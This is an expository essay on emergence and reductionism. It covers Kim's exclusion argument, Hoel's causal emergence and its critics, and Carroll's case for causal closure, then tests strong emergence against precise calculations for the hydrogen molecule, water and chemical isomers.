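A wheel constrains how its atoms move but adds no new kind of force. An iron atom 30 centimetres from the axle of a wheel that turns once a second needs a pull of about 10⁻²⁴ newtons towards the centre to keep moving in a circle. Its neighbours supply this pull through the same electrical bonds that hold the iron together when the wheel is still, and those bonds could pull about a million billion times harder before breaking. Someone could calculate the motion of every atom from the forces exerted by its neighbours, the road and gravity, and find that they all go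 round, without referring to the wheel as a whole.

Ellis describes the computer in much the same terms. In Schrödinger's equation, a term called the potential represents the combined effect of everything that pushes or pulls on an electron. The wiring guides the electrons because it determines the potential. A different program gives a different potential, so the program does steer the electrons through ordinary electrical forces.

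Ellis goes further and holds that physics is causally incomplete. He finds it absurd that random fluctuations in the early universe could have made the Mona Lisa inevitable. But a reductionist doesn't have to believe that they did. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many events, so the early universe may have left a great deal open. Even if it left nothing open, nobody would have had to arrange the fluctuations to produce the painting. Different fluctuations would have led to a different history, with other paintings or none.

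In a later paper, *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020), Ellis attacks *causal closure*, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. He points out that organisms and machines are open to their surroundings, so what happens inside them does not depend on their own particles alone. But food, light and keystrokes also consist of particles or act through physical forces. Although the archangel therefore has to know the arrangement of the surroundings as well, this openness doesn't show that anything other than particles and forces is at work.

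*Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) proposes a "Principle of Equal Causal Validity", according to which the laws of one level never override those of another. The wheel and the computer support this principle if it means that a programmer's explanation of what a chip does is as good as a physicist's, but not if it means that the potential only partly accounts for how the electrons move.

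### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim thought there was a problem with treating wholes as causes, even if they never override anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in five premises. Suppose someone's thirst makes them reach for a glass of water.

1. *Supervenient dependence.* Whenever someone is thirsty, their brain is in some physical state that guarantees that they are thirsty.
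2. *Reality.* Thirst is real.
3. *Efficacy.* Thirst has effects.
4. *Distinctness.* Thirst is not the same thing as the brain state.
5. *Causal closure.* Every physical effect has a purely physical cause.

The movement of the hand is a physical effect, so by premise 5 it has a physical cause, presumably the brain state. By premises 2 and 3, thirst causes it too. By premise 4, these are two causes, and each is enough to produce the movement. Occasionally an event has two sufficient causes, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment. But here there would be two sufficient causes every time anyone acted on a thought.

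The problem remains if thirst causes only other mental events, such as a decision to drink. By premise 1, the decision comes with its own brain state. The brain state behind the thirst causes the one behind the decision, and so brings about the decision too.

The same argument applies to things without minds. If we replace thirst with an enzyme, a cell or a wheel, the particles still seem to cause everything the whole was supposed to cause. To resolve this, we have to give up a premise or explain why it is harmless for an effect to have two causes.

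| Position | What it gives up | What it implies about thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism (Kim's choice) | Distinctness | Thirst is the brain state, so there is one cause |
| Eliminativism | Reality | There are only neurons, and no thirst |
| Epiphenomenalism | Efficacy | Thirst occurs but does nothing |
| Dualism of mind and body | Supervenient dependence | The brain does not fix what the mind is like |
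| Strong emergentism | Usually causal closure | Thirst moves particles in ways that physical causes alone would not |
| Weak emergentism | None of the five | Thirst and the brain state are both causes but do not compete |

Only people who deny causal closure expect any particle to move differently than the basic laws imply. The others in the table could agree on the path of every electron in the hand and the brain, but they disagree about what counts as a cause.

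### How two causes can avoid competing

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what made the difference and leave out the rest. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too, so it is better to say that the triangle's being red caused the pecking. Its being red can be a cause even though its being scarlet was enough, because being scarlet is one way of being red. Yablo thought that mental states are related to brain states in the same way. When a thirsty person reaches for a glass, they would still have been thirsty and reached for it if a few neurons had fired differently.

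How much detail you need about a cause depends on the effect you want to predict. *Causal Emergence* (Eberhardt and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a penalty kick. A goalkeeper needs only a rough description of the kick to predict whether the ball will go left or right, but could need a very precise one to predict exactly where it will cross the line.

Jessica Wilson's theory gives a different reason why thirst and the brain state do not compete as causes. Every power of a weakly emergent feature is also a power of its physical state. The power of thirst to move the hand is therefore one of the brain state's own powers, and only one power is at work when the hand moves. Sydney Shoemaker compared cases like this to a firing squad in which only one bullet hits. The salvo and that bullet both kill the victim, but they are not independent causes of the death, because the bullet is part of the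 salvo.

The encyclopedia cites critics, such as John Heil, who ask why we should count thirst as a further thing if it brings no powers of its own. Kim thought we shouldn't, since he saw no point in adding emergent properties to the world unless they bring new causal powers.

James Woodward's 2003 account of causation is closer to how scientists work. Roughly, one thing causes another if someone could change the second by intervening on the first, without affecting the second by some other route. A programmer who changes one line of a program changes which way electrons flow in the chip, so the program is a cause of the flow. This is an everyday case of downward causation. One objection is that nobody can change the program without moving some charges in the memory, so perhaps the charges alone caused the flow. Woodward replied that it makes no sense to require the charges to stay fixed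 while the program changes, because the program consists of an arrangement of charges.

All three replies show that wholes can be causes without breaking any basic law. Because they leave those laws intact, none of them supports Broad. Yablo's red triangle reflects only the light that its scarlet surface reflects, and the programmer's electrons move only as the potential determines.

### Four states or two

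The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues tried to show with numbers that a whole can be a better cause than its parts. To calculate their measure, *effective information*, an experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and measures, in bits, how much information the chosen state gives about the next one. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

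Suppose that a system has four states. Three of them, A, B and C, shuffle at random among themselves, while D always stays as it is. The chances of going from one state to another are as follows:

```
              next state
now       A      B      C      D
A        1/3    1/3    1/3     0
B        1/3    1/3    1/3     0
C        1/3    1/3    1/3     0
D         0      0      0      1
```

We can calculate the effective information in three steps:

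1. If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four. Someone who doesn't know the choice is therefore uncertain by log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
2. Someone who knows that the choice was D has no uncertainty. If the choice was A, B or C, three outcomes remain equally likely, an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. That happens three quarters of the time, so the average is 1.19 bits.
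3. Knowing the choice has removed 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits of uncertainty. This is the effective information.

When A, B and C are treated as a single state, M, the system has two states, M and D, and each always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses M and D equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state. Knowing the choice removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit.

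The summary scores higher than the detailed description, and Hoel calls this gain *causal emergence*. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) extends the example to any number of states. With a thousand states, 999 of which shuffle, the detailed description's score drops to about 0.01 bits, while the summary's stays at 1.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, considers the whole's apparent advantage "a normalization issue". The experimenter put the system in D a quarter of the time in the detailed calculation and half the time in the summary. If we use a quarter in both, the summary also scores 0.81 bits. If we use half in both, and divide the other half equally among A, B and C, the detailed description also scores 1 bit. Whenever the choices match, the summary cannot score higher, because anyone who knows the detailed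 state can work out the summary from it.

Eberhardt and Lee make a related complaint, that the equal choices come from the experimenter and may have nothing to do with how the system behaves in nature. One consequence is that whether a system shows causal emergence can depend on how often someone observes it. In one of their examples, two of a system's three states have the same chance of leading to the third, so merging those two loses no information about when the system will be in the third. Over one time step, the merged description scores higher than the detailed one (0.31 bits to 0.28), so the system shows causal emergence. Over two steps, the detailed description scores higher (0.052 bits to 0.049), so an observer who checks only every other step finds none.

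In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst raises a different objection, which would apply even if the choices matched. He argues that anyone who intervenes on a whole also intervenes on its parts, since putting the system in M means putting it in A, B or C. If M had extra causal power, something extra should happen among A, B and C, but nothing does. Dewhurst still thinks Hoel has found a good way to measure which description explains most, and that the summaries it picks out are real patterns in Dennett's sense.

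Hoel and a colleague accept part of the criticism. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) confirms that average effective information shows no gain if each state counts as often as it actually occurs, but reports gains for every other measure it tests. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel replaced effective information with a measure that combines how reliably each state leads to a particular next state and how reliably each outcome points back to a particular cause. He still recommends counting all states equally at every scale, because it would be odd if the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb depended on how many atoms each contained, but the new theory can find a gain without doing so.

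In the four-state example, one version of the new score is the effective information divided by the maximum possible for a system with that many states. The detailed description gets 0.81 out of 2 bits, or 0.41, and the summary gets 1 out of 1. If the system is in D a quarter of the time in both calculations, the summary falls to 0.81 but still scores higher, so Aaronson's correction no longer removes the gain. But the detailed description scores lower only because nobody can predict which of A, B and C will come next, and the summary doesn't distinguish between them. Both descriptions predict perfectly whether the system will be in D.

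Hoel accepts that his large-scale descriptions are fully reducible, and in the 2025 version they add to the causal work of the small scale without replacing it. He also grants that the gain disappears if each detailed state always leads to its own unique successor. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* treats a gas as a typical example of causal emergence, because its molecules seem to move at random while its pressure and temperature obey exact laws. But if the molecules follow Newton's laws, their motion seems random only because we do not know where they are. Hoel replies that any model of less than the whole universe will contain some uncertainty. That may be so, but then the gain is a feature of the models people can use and does not change how any molecule moves.

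### Whether physics leaves room for an unknown influence

A whole can override the basic laws only if causal closure is false. *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) defends rejecting closure, arguing that people believe in it more from metaphysical commitment than from evidence. Sean Carroll argues that there is plenty of evidence for closure, at least for the matter that makes up molecules and living things.

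*The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) starts from the theory that physicists use for all known particles and forces, including gravity where it is weak. It is a *quantum field theory*, which treats particles as vibrations of fields that fill space. Physicists can tell from a theory of this kind where it might fail, which they could not do with Newton's law of gravity. The theory is accurate as long as the energy of each colliding particle stays below a certain limit, whatever happens above it.

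Physicists have tested this theory up to about 10¹¹ electron volts per particle. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electron volts, and even the nuclear reactions in the Sun stay below 10⁹ electron volts. Everyday matter is therefore well inside the tested range. That leaves two ways the theory could fail to account for something in a cell or a brain.

The known fields might behave slightly differently from how the theory describes them. Carroll accepts that infinitely many further terms could be added to the equations, but their effects shrink as the energy falls below the limit, and they should be negligible at the energies of chemistry.

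There might also be unknown particles or forces. Any particle that affects electrons should sometimes appear when electrons collide with their antiparticles, so physicists can look for it in accelerators. They have measured how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of light particle it can decay into. The result allows for 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino or similar particle, and three kinds of neutrino are known. An unknown particle with a mass below about 4 × 10¹⁰ electron volts would therefore have to interact with matter even more weakly than neutrinos do. Only about one of the 10²¹ or so neutrinos that pass through a person in a lifetime interacts with an atom in the body. Particles above 10¹¹ electron volts would be too heavy for accelerators, but there could be no more than about three in each litre of space, or they would outweigh all the dark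 matter in our region.

A new force might be too weak for accelerators to detect but still add up over many particles, as gravity does. Physicists have looked for one by measuring the forces between objects made of different materials. At distances of a tenth of a millimetre or more, any such force must be weaker than gravity, which is far too weak to matter between two cells. At the distance between neighbouring atoms, the new force must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

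Carroll concludes that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known, though he stresses that his argument is not a proof and that nobody can use these laws to work out psychology or economics. He lists some loopholes, and a strong emergentist could use any of them.

One loophole is a force that depends on how particles are arranged. The theory assumes that interactions are local, so the field around an object is the sum of the fields of its particles. Carroll allows that, without this assumption, the same electrons, protons and neutrons might produce a force when they form a brain but none when they form a cantaloupe. This would be a configurational force of the kind McLaughlin attributed to Broad. Carroll says that, as far as he knows, nobody has investigated the possibility carefully, and that there isn't much reason to.

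The emergentist's best answer is that existing experiments would not detect a force that appears only in cells or brains, because accelerators collide a few particles at a time and searches for new forces use simple lumps of matter. Carroll rules out such a force by assuming locality, and Broad questioned an assumption of this kind for silver chloride. But locality has passed every test so far, so the emergentist needs a positive reason to expect it to fail in a particular kind of whole.

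Another loophole is chance. Quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of measurement results, and a whole might influence which result occurs. But if a person's intentions regularly made some results more likely, the frequencies would differ from those probabilities, and physicists could detect the difference with enough measurements. If the frequencies always matched, it would be hard to see how the intentions were controlling anything.

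A third reply is to question whether large things depend on small ones. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) suggests that people believe they do because of everyday experience, such as seeing that cloth consists of threads, and that the belief has held up down to the size of atoms but may fail at much smaller scales. Even if that is right, it doesn't mean that cells can influence their electrons.

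Carroll challenges anyone who takes one of these routes to write down the changed equation. The new term would have to keep probabilities adding up to one, and whoever proposed it would have to explain what happens to energy. Carroll and Parola add that the term must not make matter unstable. Nobody seems to have produced such an equation for a cell or a brain. If someone did, chemists could look for its effects in the energies and shapes of molecules, and biologists in the energy that animals take in and give off.

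## Chemistry: how far quantum mechanics fixes the behaviour of molecules

Broad thought chemistry offered the most plausible case of new laws, and others also suspected that the physics of his day was not enough. The American chemist G. N. Lewis proposed in 1916 that atoms bond by sharing pairs of electrons. The next year he asked whether chemists would have to revise Coulomb's law, the rule for how electric charges attract and repel, at very short distances.

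In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that physicists completely knew the laws needed for "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry". The only difficulty, he said, was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry quotes this passage in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry* because he doubts it. He thinks people have mostly assumed, not shown, that the known equations determine what molecules do. The smallest neutral molecule is a good place to start checking, because its equations are not too complicated.

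### Why two hydrogen atoms stick together

A hydrogen molecule consists of two protons and two electrons. Each electron attracts both protons, the protons repel each other, and so do the electrons. Schrödinger's equation for the molecule contains only these six interactions and the masses of the particles. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London solved it approximately and found that the molecule has less energy than two separate hydrogen atoms, so the atoms stay together. *From the Kołos-Wolniewicz calculations to the quantum-electrodynamic treatment of the hydrogen molecule* (Puchalski, Moszyński and Komasa, 2023) treats their calculation as the start of quantum chemistry.

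Heitler and London began with electron 1 on atom A and electron 2 on atom B, an arrangement in which the electrical forces produce very little attraction. But electrons are indistinguishable, so the arrangement with the two electrons swapped is equally valid, and quantum mechanics requires a combination of both. If we add the two arrangements, the energy falls as the atoms approach, until they are a short distance apart, and the calculation gives about two thirds of the measured bond strength. If we subtract one from the other, the atoms repel.

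The rule about swapping electrons applies to single atoms as well as molecules. Werner Heisenberg had used it in 1926 to explain the light given off by helium atoms, which have two electrons each. Broad's archangel could therefore learn the rule from helium and apply it to the hydrogen molecule without ever having seen one.

Heitler and London kept the protons still, and nobody had a rigorous proof that the real molecule, with moving protons, holds together until the early 1990s. Richard (2026), in *Stability of the Hydrogen Molecule and Related Issues*, recalls that after he and the mathematical physicist Jürg Fröhlich's group in Zurich found one, experimental colleagues told him how relieved they were that hydrogen would not suddenly fall apart. The argument starts from a molecule of two electrons and two positrons, which are particles like electrons but with positive charge. Egil Hylleraas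 and Aadne Ore had shown in 1947 that this molecule is stable. From there it goes as follows:

1. Take two positive and two negative particles, all of the same mass. By Hylleraas and Ore's result, they form a stable molecule.
2. Make the positive particles heavier and the negative ones lighter, in such a way that an atom made of one of each keeps the same energy.
3. This change adds a term to the equation that reverses its sign if all the charges are swapped. The equal-mass molecule looks the same after such a swap, so the term averages to zero in it.
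4. The average energy of any state is at least as high as the lowest energy the system can have, a fact called the *variational principle*. The equal-mass state still has its old average energy, so the lowest energy of the new molecule is no higher than that.
5. Two separate atoms have the same energy as before, so the molecule is still stable. This holds for every mass ratio, including hydrogen's, which is 1,836.

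### The strength of one bond

The *dissociation energy* of hydrogen is the energy needed to split a molecule into its two atoms. In 1913 Niels Bohr estimated it at about 2.6 electron volts from his early model of the atom, while the chemist Irving Langmuir measured about 5.7. Twenty years later Hubert James and Albert Coolidge calculated it with the new quantum mechanics, using a 13-term formula that included the distance between the two electrons. They got 4.454 electron volts, and the measured value was 4.46, give or take 0.04.

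In the 1960s Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz used electronic computers to calculate a much more accurate dissociation energy for the hydrogen molecule, 36,117.4 cm⁻¹. Gerhard Herzberg and A. Monfils had measured 36,113.0, with an uncertainty of 0.3. The difference was only about one part in 8,000, but the calculated bond was stronger than the measured one. By the variational principle, an imperfect calculation gives the molecule too much energy, so it should make the bond look too weak. Either someone had made a mistake or the equation left something out. McLaughlin's configurational forces would cause this kind of gap if they added a small repulsion between the bonded atoms.

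Kołos and Wolniewicz repeated the calculation with more digits and got the same answer. In 1970 Herzberg and William Stwalley independently measured the energy again, and the new values agreed with the calculation.

Experimenters have since improved the measurement by a factor of about 10,000. They do not pull the molecule apart directly. Instead, they measure the energy needed to remove one electron from it, which leaves a hydrogen molecule with a single electron. They add the energy needed to break this ion into a hydrogen atom and a bare proton, and subtract the energy released when the proton takes the electron back:

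124,417.491098 + 21,379.350250 − 109,678.771743 = 36,118.069605 cm⁻¹

Beyer, Hölsch and colleagues (2019) report these figures in *Determination of the Interval between the Ground States of Para- and Ortho-H2* and give an uncertainty of 0.000031. The middle number comes from a calculation for the one-electron ion, so the result tests whether the same theory still works for two electrons and a full chemical bond.

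The calculated value has three main ingredients, which Puchalski's review lists:

| Contribution | Energy (cm⁻¹) |
|---|---|
| Schrödinger's equation for all four particles | 36,118.7977 |
| Corrections for relativity | −0.5312 |
| Quantum electrodynamics, plus a tiny correction for the size of the proton | −0.1969 |
| Calculated total | 36,118.0696 |
| Measured by Beyer and colleagues | 36,118.0696 |

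Quantum electrodynamics is the full quantum theory of charges and light. The calculated total is 36,118.069632, with an uncertainty of 0.000026. It differs from the measurement by less than one part in a billion, which is within the uncertainties. The inputs are the masses of the particles, the strength of electromagnetism and the size of the proton, and nobody adjusted them to fit the molecule.

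In 2009 theory and experiment matched to within 0.0001 cm⁻¹, but *Benchmarking theory with an improved measurement of the ionization and dissociation energies* (Hölsch, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the match was accidental. The theorists had underestimated how the motion of the protons changes the correction for relativity. Their revised results disagreed with the measurements until a new calculation treated this motion properly. In 2023 Puchalski and his co-authors also reported an unexplained difference of about 0.00006 cm⁻¹ between theory and experiment in several spectral lines of HD, a hydrogen molecule in which one nucleus has an extra neutron. They suspected that the calculations had left out an effect of the nuclear masses. Krzysztof Pachucki has since calculated the energies of ordinary hydrogen to within seven parts in ten billion, and reports that the earlier discrepancies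 with the best measurements have disappeared.

Researchers are still refining calculations and measurements of molecular hydrogen. *Electron-nucleus Araki-Sucher correction in the hydrogen molecule isotopologues* (2025) adds a correction of roughly 0.00001 cm⁻¹, and Ubachs (2026), in *Tests of QED in molecular hydrogen*, announced a measurement accurate to about 0.000007 cm⁻¹.

These numbers imply that a new force acting only when two hydrogen atoms join could change the energy of the bond by no more than about three parts in a billion.

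### Liquid water

Someone who believes in new laws could object that two atoms are too simple a system to show them. Water was Mill's example of a compound with no trace of its ingredients' properties, and liquid water is much harder to calculate than hydrogen. Researchers simulate it by following a few dozen to a few thousand molecules in an imaginary box. They calculate the energy of the electrons for the positions of the nuclei, work out the force on each nucleus, move the nuclei forward by about half a femtosecond (5 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds), then repeat the process.

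Simulations of liquid water depend on how accurately they calculate the electrons' energy. Most use density functional theory, which needs an approximate formula, and different formulas predict different properties for the liquid. In a 2017 comparison, a popular formula made water about 15% less dense than it really is, so ice would have sunk in it. A newer one made it about 5% too dense. Researchers tend to choose the formula that works best for water, which fits the calculation to experiment even when no number in the formula comes from water data.

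Coupled cluster theory, a more accurate method, accounts step by step for the way electrons avoid one another. It is too slow for a box of liquid, so researchers apply it to small clusters of molecules and train a fast substitute, often a neural network, on the results. In 2022 János Daru, Harald Forbert, Jörg Behler and Dominik Marx simulated liquid water this way, and the distances they calculated between neighbouring molecules were close to those measured with X-rays and neutrons. A year later Sigbjørn Bore and Francesco Paesani calculated which forms of ice are stable at which temperatures and pressures, and their diagram closely resembles the measured one.

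In Bore and Paesani's model of water, ordinary ice still melts about ten degrees below its real melting point. A small error in energy can cause this, because melting depends on a slight difference between two large energies. Near the melting point, ten degrees shifts the balance between ice and liquid by about 0.2 kilojoules per mole. Separating the molecules of ice completely takes about 51 kilojoules per mole, so an error of less than half a percent is enough.

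The model uses no measurements of liquid water or ice. Its only experimental input is a description of how a single molecule bends and stretches, which earlier theorists had adjusted to match the spectrum of water vapour. Broad's test allows this, since the archangel may study the parts on their own. So the simulations do derive the liquid from its molecules, though only roughly. A new force that changed energies by a fraction of a percent could go undetected in them, but not in the calculations for hydrogen.

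Hendry also argues from the fact that water molecules keep splitting into ions, one with an extra proton and one with a proton missing. At any moment there is about one pair of ions for every 550 million molecules. An extra proton can hop to the next molecule, which passes on a different proton, so charge moves through the liquid without any one particle travelling far. No collection of separate neutral molecules can conduct electricity like this. Reductionists reply that this ability comes from the molecules and their interactions. Hendry objects that reductionism becomes true by definition if every ability that could arise from an interaction already counts as belonging to the molecules. He calls the debate a draw in the absence of a specific scientific argument.

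His objection is fair, but a calculation can test whether the known forces make water split. In 2001 Phillip Geissler and colleagues simulated this splitting with 32 water molecules, using only electrons, nuclei and the electrical forces between them. A chance fluctuation in the surrounding molecules weakened a bond, a proton moved along a chain of neighbouring molecules, and the ions stayed apart if the chain then broke. The simulation needed no added rule that water conducts. It used an approximate density functional, so it is better evidence for how water splits than for exactly how often.

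### One equation for two substances

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, boils at 78°C, while dimethyl ether, a gas used in spray cans, boils at −24°C. Both have the formula C₂H₆O, so a molecule of either consists of two carbon nuclei, six hydrogen nuclei, one oxygen nucleus and 26 electrons. In ethanol the oxygen is bonded to a carbon and a hydrogen, and in the ether it is bonded to both carbons. Substances that differ only in how the same atoms are connected or arranged are called *isomers*.

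The full equation for ethanol has a term for the motion of each of the 35 particles and one for the electrical energy of each of the 595 pairs. The equation for dimethyl ether has the same terms. Hendry calls this energy expression the *resultant* Hamiltonian because it results only from the particles and their interactions. It does not specify which atoms are bonded to which.

Chemists do not solve this equation for molecules of ethanol's size. They use a method that Max Born and J. Robert Oppenheimer introduced in 1927, which relies on nuclei being thousands of times heavier than electrons and therefore moving much more slowly:

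1. Treat the motion of the electrons and that of the nuclei as separate problems.
2. Choose a position for every nucleus and hold the nuclei there.
3. Solve the equation for the electrons alone, which gives an energy for that arrangement.
4. Repeat this for other arrangements nearby. The energies form a landscape, and a stable molecule sits at the bottom of a valley.
5. Let the nuclei move within the valley.

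In practice, someone studying ethanol puts the nuclei in ethanol's known arrangement at step 2. Hendry calls the resulting expression a *configurational* Hamiltonian. Manafu (2015), in *A Novel Approach to Emergence in Chemistry*, gives Hendry's example of carbon dioxide, which physicists treat as a set of vibrating and rotating parts only after assuming that its three atoms lie in a straight line. Hendry argues that this shape comes from chemistry and not from the equation.

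The theoretical chemists Guy Woolley and Brian Sutcliffe argue that the method should not be called an approximation, because it changes the mathematical character of the problem. An approximation usually gives nearly the same answer to the same question. The original equation treats all directions in space alike and all six hydrogen nuclei alike, so its lowest-energy solution does too. In that solution no particular hydrogen is the one bonded to oxygen, and the molecule does not point in any direction. Similarly, hydrogen chloride has a negative end and a positive end, but the exact solution for its lowest-energy state has no electric dipole moment. Step 2 removes this symmetry, and the shapes that chemists rely on appear.

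Hans Primas, another theoretical chemist, concluded that quantum mechanics is incomplete or false. Hendry concludes instead that a molecule's shape may be strongly emergent. He thinks this could be so without the particles breaking any law, if the basic laws leave several outcomes open and the structure of the whole settles which one occurs. On this view, quantum mechanics resembles thermodynamics, which limits every engine without determining how any engine is built. The structure also constrains how the nuclei and electrons move, which would make this a case of downward causation. Hendry says the evidence supports this reading at least as well as reductionism, but that he is not committed to it.

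Hendry can also point out that chemists worked out the structures of molecules in the 1860s, about sixty years before quantum mechanics, and that physics has since added detail to those structures without overturning them. Linus Pauling regarded quantum chemistry as a synthesis of physics with what chemists already knew about structure. John Slater thought its simplified models only stood in for exact equations that nobody could solve. Hendry finds Pauling's description more accurate, because people have rarely used the exact theory to justify the simplifications.

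### How much of the shape the equation contains

Hendry's argument combines several problems that need different answers.

Choosing the nuclei's positions in advance saves work but isn't necessary. If someone calculated the energy for every arrangement of the nine nuclei, the landscape would have one valley for ethanol and another for dimethyl ether, without either shape being put in. Ethanol's valley would be about half an electron volt deeper. Franklin and Seifert (2024), in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, likewise say that chemists could in principle go through all the arrangements but in practice only look at the ones they know. Some programs now search for the valleys automatically, starting from just a list of atoms, and find known isomers.

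This doesn't answer Woolley and Sutcliffe, since the search still holds the nuclei fixed. But for very small molecules, people have solved the equation without fixing them. *Relativistic Correction from the Four-Body Nonadiabatic Exponential Wave Function* (Pachucki and Komasa, 2024) treats electrons and nuclei alike. In the lowest-energy state of hydrogen, the two protons are about 0.77 ångströms apart on average (an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres), with a spread of about 0.09. The state is symmetrical, because the line between the protons is equally likely to point in any direction, but it still contains a bond length. In 2011 Edit Mátyus and colleagues found the triangle that chemists draw in the exact solution for a five-particle ion made of two ordinary hydrogen nuclei, one heavy hydrogen nucleus and two electrons.

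Because the full solution is symmetric, it does not give a molecule's orientation, but it can still describe the molecule's shape. Losing the orientation seems harmless, because an isolated molecule in empty space has no preferred direction. The dipole moment of hydrogen chloride is zero in this solution for the same reason, although the charges are still unevenly spread between the two nuclei.

Hasok Chang and others object that fixed nuclei contradict Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which forbids a particle to have both an exact position and an exact speed. They do, but they are only an intermediate step in the calculation. In the final result the nuclei are never still, and the distance between the protons has a spread.

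Isomers such as ethanol and dimethyl ether are a harder case, because the same Schrödinger equation allows both. Hendry says that an equation which does not determine which one arises is a very weak kind of "theory of everything". But a dynamical law never determines what happens without a starting state, and Hendry himself describes Newton's laws as fixing the future of the planets *given* their current positions and momenta. Newton's laws also allow a solar system with twelve planets, and this is not taken to show that the number of planets is strongly emergent. Which isomer a sample contains depends on how it was made, because Schrödinger's equation implies that a molecule that starts out as dimethyl ether will stay dimethyl ether for longer than anyone could wait. To become ethanol, its nuclei would have to tunnel through a high and wide barrier.

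Pierre Claverie and Simon Diner, two of the theoretical chemists whom Franklin and Seifert quote, wrote that if every molecule were in the lowest-energy state of its full Schrödinger equation, isomers would be equally likely arrangements within one state. That is too strong for ethanol and dimethyl ether, because the energy difference between them, half an electronvolt, is far larger than the effect of tunnelling, so the lowest state is almost purely ethanol. The equal mixture occurs when two arrangements have the same energy, as the left- and right-handed forms of a molecule do, apart from a tiny effect of the weak nuclear force.

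Friedrich Hund noticed the difficulty with handed molecules in 1927. Ignoring that effect, the lowest-energy state of such a molecule is an equal combination of the left-handed and right-handed forms, yet chemists always find one or the other. Hund explained that tunnelling between the two can take so long that a molecule that starts out left-handed stays left-handed. That is right, as with Anderson's sugars, but it does not explain how the first left-handed molecule came to be that way if the laws are the same for both hands.

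### Surroundings and measurements

The chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri answers that molecules are never isolated from their surroundings. If a gas molecule bounces off a molecule that is in an equal combination of its left- and right-handed forms, it leaves in a slightly different way depending on which form it meets, so the surroundings now carry a trace of the form. After a few such collisions, no experiment on the handed molecule alone could reveal that it had ever been in a combination. This process is called *decoherence*, and in ordinary surroundings it can take as little as a few femtoseconds. Scerri concludes that treating the nuclei as fixed is a convenience of the theory and does not show that a molecule's shape is something more than its particles.

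Decoherence explains why chemists never observe combinations of shapes, and why they find the shapes themselves instead of something in between. It uses only the Schrödinger equation, applied to the molecule and the particles around it. But it does not produce one shape. Afterwards the joint state of the molecule and its surroundings still contains both a left-handed molecule with one set of recoiling gas molecules and a right-handed molecule with another. Manafu says that decoherence just moves the problem to the environment. Scerri accepts that it predicts no particular result, and adds that collapse to a single result must happen everywhere, whether or not anyone is watching. As Manafu notes, making that claim means taking sides on how to interpret quantum mechanics.

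Franklin and Seifert think this was the real subject all along. They use the philosopher Tim Maudlin's statement of the *measurement problem*, which consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

- The wave function of a system describes it completely.
- The wave function always changes as Schrödinger's equation requires.
- Measurements have single, definite results.

When a device measures the handedness of a molecule in an equal combination of left- and right-handed forms, the device itself ends up in a combination of two readings, according to the Schrödinger equation. If the wave function is a complete description, no further fact determines which reading is correct, yet the chemist sees only one. Physicists face the same conflict when they measure the spin of a single electron. Franklin and Seifert argue that Hund's paradox, the isomers and the broken symmetry of ammonia are all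 cases of this measurement problem, so any solution to it would also solve them.

Three well-known types of solution each drop one of the claims. In the *many-worlds* interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett, measurements do not have single results. Both forms of the molecule exist, in branches of the world that no longer affect each other, and the molecule has a definite hand in each. In the *de Broglie–Bohm* theory, the wave function is not a complete description. The particles always have definite positions, the wave guides them, and their starting positions determine which hand a chemist finds. *Collapse* theories change Schrödinger's equation so that wave functions occasionally collapse to one place by themselves.

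Collapse theories add a new basic law whose effects grow with the number of particles. It is not the kind of law Broad wanted, because it applies to every particle in the same way, whether or not the particles form a chemical compound. In the best-known version, from 1986, each proton or neutron collapses about once in 10¹⁶ seconds. An ethanol molecule has 46 of them, so it would collapse about once in seven million years. A laboratory instrument has so many that it collapses almost at once, which also collapses the molecule it is measuring.

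These theories also disagree about what a molecule is like when it is isolated, meaning that nothing measures or disturbs it. Hendry assumes that an isolated molecule has the shape chemists draw and that quantum mechanics fails to predict it. According to Franklin and Seifert, on the many-worlds interpretation an isolated molecule usually has no definite shape, though there are exceptions, such as a sugar that a living thing has made in one form. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the molecule's particles have definite positions, but while different parts of the wave interfere, the particles can follow paths that look nothing like a chemist's diagram. If an isolated molecule has no shape, then failing to predict one is not a flaw in quantum mechanics.

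A single electron raises the same problem, so the problem belongs to the foundations of physics rather than to chemistry, which weakens Hendry's case. But this also makes the reductionist's claim conditional. Each of these solutions has a way of providing a definite shape, but until physicists know which solution is right, nobody can say exactly how that shape follows from the basic laws.

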